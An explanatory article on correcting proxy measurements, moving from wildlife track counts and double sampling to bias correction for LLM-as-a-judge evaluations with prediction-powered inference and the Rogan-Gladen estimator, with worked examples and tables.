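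### The dispute over wildlife indices

Biologists can rarely count every animal in a large area. Instead they count tracks, dung or photographs from automatic cameras, and treat the count as an index of abundance. The count depends on two things:

C = p × N

Here C is the count, N is the number of animals present, and p is the detection rate, meaning the average count per animal. For tracks and dung, p can exceed 1 because one animal leaves many signs.

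*On Indices of Population Abundance* recounts the ecologist D. R. Anderson's well-known 2001 objection that many investigators report the count C as "relative abundance" without measuring p, the probability of detection. If a count rises from 20 to 40, the population may have doubled, or the same animals may have moved around twice as much. Pollock, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Large scale wildlife monitoring studies*, point out that comparing raw counts between places or years assumes a constant p, which they say is clearly false in many field studies. Jennelle, Runge and MacKenzie (2002), in *The use of photographic rates to estimate densities of tigers*, worried that a proposal to use camera-trap rates in place of tiger density would discourage people from estimating density directly.

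Defenders of indices reply that the alternatives are often impractical. Johnson (2008) argues in *In Defense of Indices* that methods for estimating detection are valuable but probably suit intensive studies of a few bird species, not extensive surveys of many. Stephens, Pettorelli and colleagues add in *Management by proxy?* that some decisions do not require absolute numbers, and that in several studies track counts have been proportional, or at least linearly related, to the true abundance of carnivores. For an elusive species, many tracks may give a less uncertain estimate than a few sightings. But comparing relative numbers still requires comparable detection. A biologist who compares tracks in forest and farmland could mistake a difference in how far animals walk for a difference in how many there are.

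The critics' assumption is stricter than necessary for studying trends. *Density estimation in wildlife surveys* (Bart, Droege and colleagues, 2004) shows that the detection probability, p, may vary from year to year as long as it has no long-term trend. Random variation in p makes a population trend harder to see, but a steady drift can hide it. If a population falls by 2 per cent a year and detection rises by 2 per cent a year, the population will be 18 per cent smaller after ten years but the index will have barely changed. Because nobody can detect that drift from the index alone, Pollock and colleagues and Bart and colleagues both recommend measuring abundance directly at some of the sites.

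### Double sampling

In double sampling, surveyors make a rapid count at every site in a large sample, then measure abundance directly at a random subset of those sites. The ratio estimate of the average number of animals per site is

N̂ = x̄′ × (ȳ / x̄)

where x̄′ is the average rapid count at all the sites, and x̄ and ȳ are the average rapid and direct counts at the subset.

*Double sampling to estimate density and population trends in birds* (Bart and Earnst, 2002) applied this method to shorebirds on the tundra of northern Alaska. A rapid survey covered about ten hectares an hour. An intensive survey included three thorough searches and took about three hours per hectare, 30 times as long. The rapid surveys found 79 per cent of the birds present, so dividing the rapid counts by 0.79 corrected them. The intensive surveys took only 20 per cent of the total effort.

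The ratio estimate works best when the relation between the two counts is a straight line through zero. Collins, in *Guidelines for Using Double Sampling in Avian Population Monitoring*, explains that this is unlikely when sites have few birds and observers miss most of them, because a rapid count of zero will often mean that birds were present but unseen. A regression estimate allows for this:

N̂ = ȳ + b(x̄′ − x̄)

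where b is the slope of the line that predicts direct counts from rapid ones. Suppose rapid counts average 6 birds at all sites. At the subset, rapid counts average 5 and direct counts average 8. The ratio estimate is 6 × 8/5 = 9.6 birds per site. If the slope is 1.2, the regression estimate is 8 + 1.2 × (6 − 5) = 9.2. The regression line also implies that sites with a rapid count of zero have 2 birds on average, whereas the ratio method assumes they have none.

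### When direct measurement alone is better

Rapid counts cost money that could pay for more direct measurements. With large samples, the variance of the regression estimate is approximately

S²(1 − ρ²)/n + S²ρ²/n′

where S² is the variance of the direct measurements, ρ is their correlation with the rapid ones, n is the number of direct measurements and n′ is the number of rapid ones. If a direct measurement costs k times as much as a rapid one, and the surveyor divides the budget in the best way, double sampling is more precise than direct measurement alone when

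ρ² > 4k / (1 + k)²

The last two columns of the table give the variance from double sampling divided by the variance from spending the same budget on direct measurements alone.

| Cost of direct relative to rapid (k) | Correlation needed | Relative variance if ρ = 0.5 | Relative variance if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.28 |

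Ahmed and Bonham, in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, describe a case that strongly favours double sampling. On Colorado rangeland, clipping and weighing a plot's plants took ten times as long as estimating their weight by eye. They calculated that a surveyor should clip 99 plots and estimate 672 by eye, at a cost of about $830, to estimate the average weight of each kind of plant with a standard error of 10 per cent. Their data for blue grama grass imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the two measurements. Reaching the same precision for that species by clipping alone would take roughly 470 plots and cost about $2,340.

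Collins describes a survey of American black ducks in eastern Canada in which double sampling did not help. Observers made rapid counts from an aeroplane and nearly complete counts from a slower helicopter. The helicopter cost about 19 times as much per segment, but the correlation between the counts was only 0.16. By the formula above, regression would need a correlation of about 0.44 at those prices to improve on helicopter counts alone. For a budget of $20,000, Collins calculated a standard error of 21 per cent of the mean for helicopter counts alone, 22 per cent for double sampling with regression and 32 per cent for double sampling with the ratio. The ratio estimate did worst because multiplying a weakly related count by 4.3 also multiplies its noise. Below a correlation of 0.25, the ratio estimate would have been worse than helicopter counts alone even if the aeroplane had been free.

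### Prediction-powered inference

An LLM judge can play the part of the aeroplane, with human graders as the helicopter. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all outputs − (judge's mean − human mean on the labelled sample)

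Suppose a judge passes 72 per cent of 10,000 outputs. On 400 of them, chosen at random, the judge passes 70 per cent and people pass 61 per cent. The corrected pass rate is 0.72 − (0.70 − 0.61) = 0.63.

The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, the choice of outputs to judge and the choice of outputs to label. Its variance is approximately

var(judge) / n + var(judge − human) / m

for n judged outputs and m labelled ones. In the example, suppose the judge passed 52 outputs that people failed and failed 16 that people passed. The 95 per cent margin of error is then about 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 5 for the 400 human labels alone. Almost all of it comes from the labels, so having the judge grade a million more outputs would hardly help.

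PPI can be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence in that case:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the labelled sample)

This has the same form as the regression estimate for birds, with λ as the slope. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. In the example the best λ is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 0.62. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes/no labels no standard method has a smaller variance in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ.

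That guarantee does not extend to very small samples, where λ and the judge's error are both hard to estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than classical methods on such samples, and its software requires at least 15 labels to report any result. Most comparisons will need far more labels than that.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per comparison, and treated a random 10 per cent of the votes as the human labels. In some cases, confidence intervals from the uncorrected judges never contained the true win rate. Those from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula.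 The correction therefore removed the judges' bias, but these judges were too inaccurate to add much information to the human votes.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An older method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity (here, the shares of good and bad outputs that it labels correctly). If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will pass a share

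p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed pass rate of 0.50 corresponds to a true rate of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. This judge overstates true pass rates below two thirds and understates those above it. If its error rates are the same for two models, it also shrinks the difference between them, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

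The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval based on the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled outputs that people failed and passed. The three terms reflect uncertainty about the observed pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Published scores that include only the first term look more precise than they are.

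The next table applies each method to the example, with 10,000 judged outputs and 200 random human labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.3 points |
| PPI | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.0 points |

Although this judge is fairly accurate, averaging the human labels alone would work slightly better than correcting the judge's scores with Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is better than chance. In their Chatbot Arena test, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, most of the possible range.

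Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that evaluators can sometimes reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that the method stays valid when the share of good answers differs between the labelled outputs and the test outputs, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Suppose the labelled answers in the example came from a stronger model that was right 80 per cent of the time. The judge would pass 76 per cent of them, so PPI would add the 4-point difference to the observed 0.50 and give 0.54, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.43.

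### Error rates that differ between models

Reusing labels this way saves money only if the judge makes the same errors on every model, and it may not. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes family bias, in which a judge is overconfident about answers from models related to it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the consequences by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

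| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction made the comparison much less accurate than no correction and made the wrong model appear clearly better. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were little better than guesses. Even PPI++, which ranked the models correctly, overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

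Fiedler recommends reporting confidence intervals for each model's J and for the difference between them. This would have revealed the problem in biology. In mathematics, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner between nearly equal models. This check also requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving. Wildlife surveys have a similar problem because detection varies between flight crews, so the waterfowl survey that Collins describes analyses each crew's area separately.

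### Rare failures and small samples

Rogan-Gladen is especially unreliable when the thing it estimates is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar comments. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5 per cent of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2 per cent. But the judge's false positive rate, estimated from 3 errors in 94, could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent, so the true figure could also be zero.

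With very few labels, a corrected rate can fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking an AI agent's transactions flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. No adjustment to a count of zero can recover those defects. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) would add back the share of defects that people found in a random sample, though a small sample might contain none.

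### What the labels must be like

Both prediction-powered inference (PPI) and double sampling require the directly measured cases to be a random sample. If graders label only the outputs that users complained about, or biologists search only the plots nearest a road, they apply the proxy's error on those cases to all the others, where it may differ. Graders can label more of the difficult outputs, but they must then record each output's chance of selection and weight the results to compensate.

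The calibration sample must also be recent. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers to a video question benchmark fixed and changed only the examples of accepted and rejected answers in the judge's prompt. Using mostly accepted examples inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points. A judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on its prompt. An evaluator who changes the prompt can re-estimate them by running the new version on outputs that people have already labelled. If the model being tested changes, the evaluator needs new human labels or a good reason to think that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample would have narrowed its own Rogan-Gladen interval for the difference between two test conditions, which ran from −0.15 to +0.20, but would not have shown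 that the error rates applied to the new cases.

These methods correct an average but leave the individual scores as unreliable as before. Dividing every shorebird count by 0.79 does not change which plot appears to have the most birds. A developer can likewise learn that about 63 per cent of outputs are acceptable without learning which ones.

Finally, the correction is only as good as the direct measurements. Bart and colleagues require the intensive bird surveys to be unbiased, and Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as the truth. If human graders share a bias, the correction moves the estimate towards that bias. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed graders the judge's verdict, which could have drawn their answers towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was. In the PPI example, suppose 5 per cent of all outputs are fluent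 but false and every grader passes them. The corrected pass rate would still be 0.63, with a margin of error of 4 points, but the share that deserved to pass would be 0.58, which is outside the interval.
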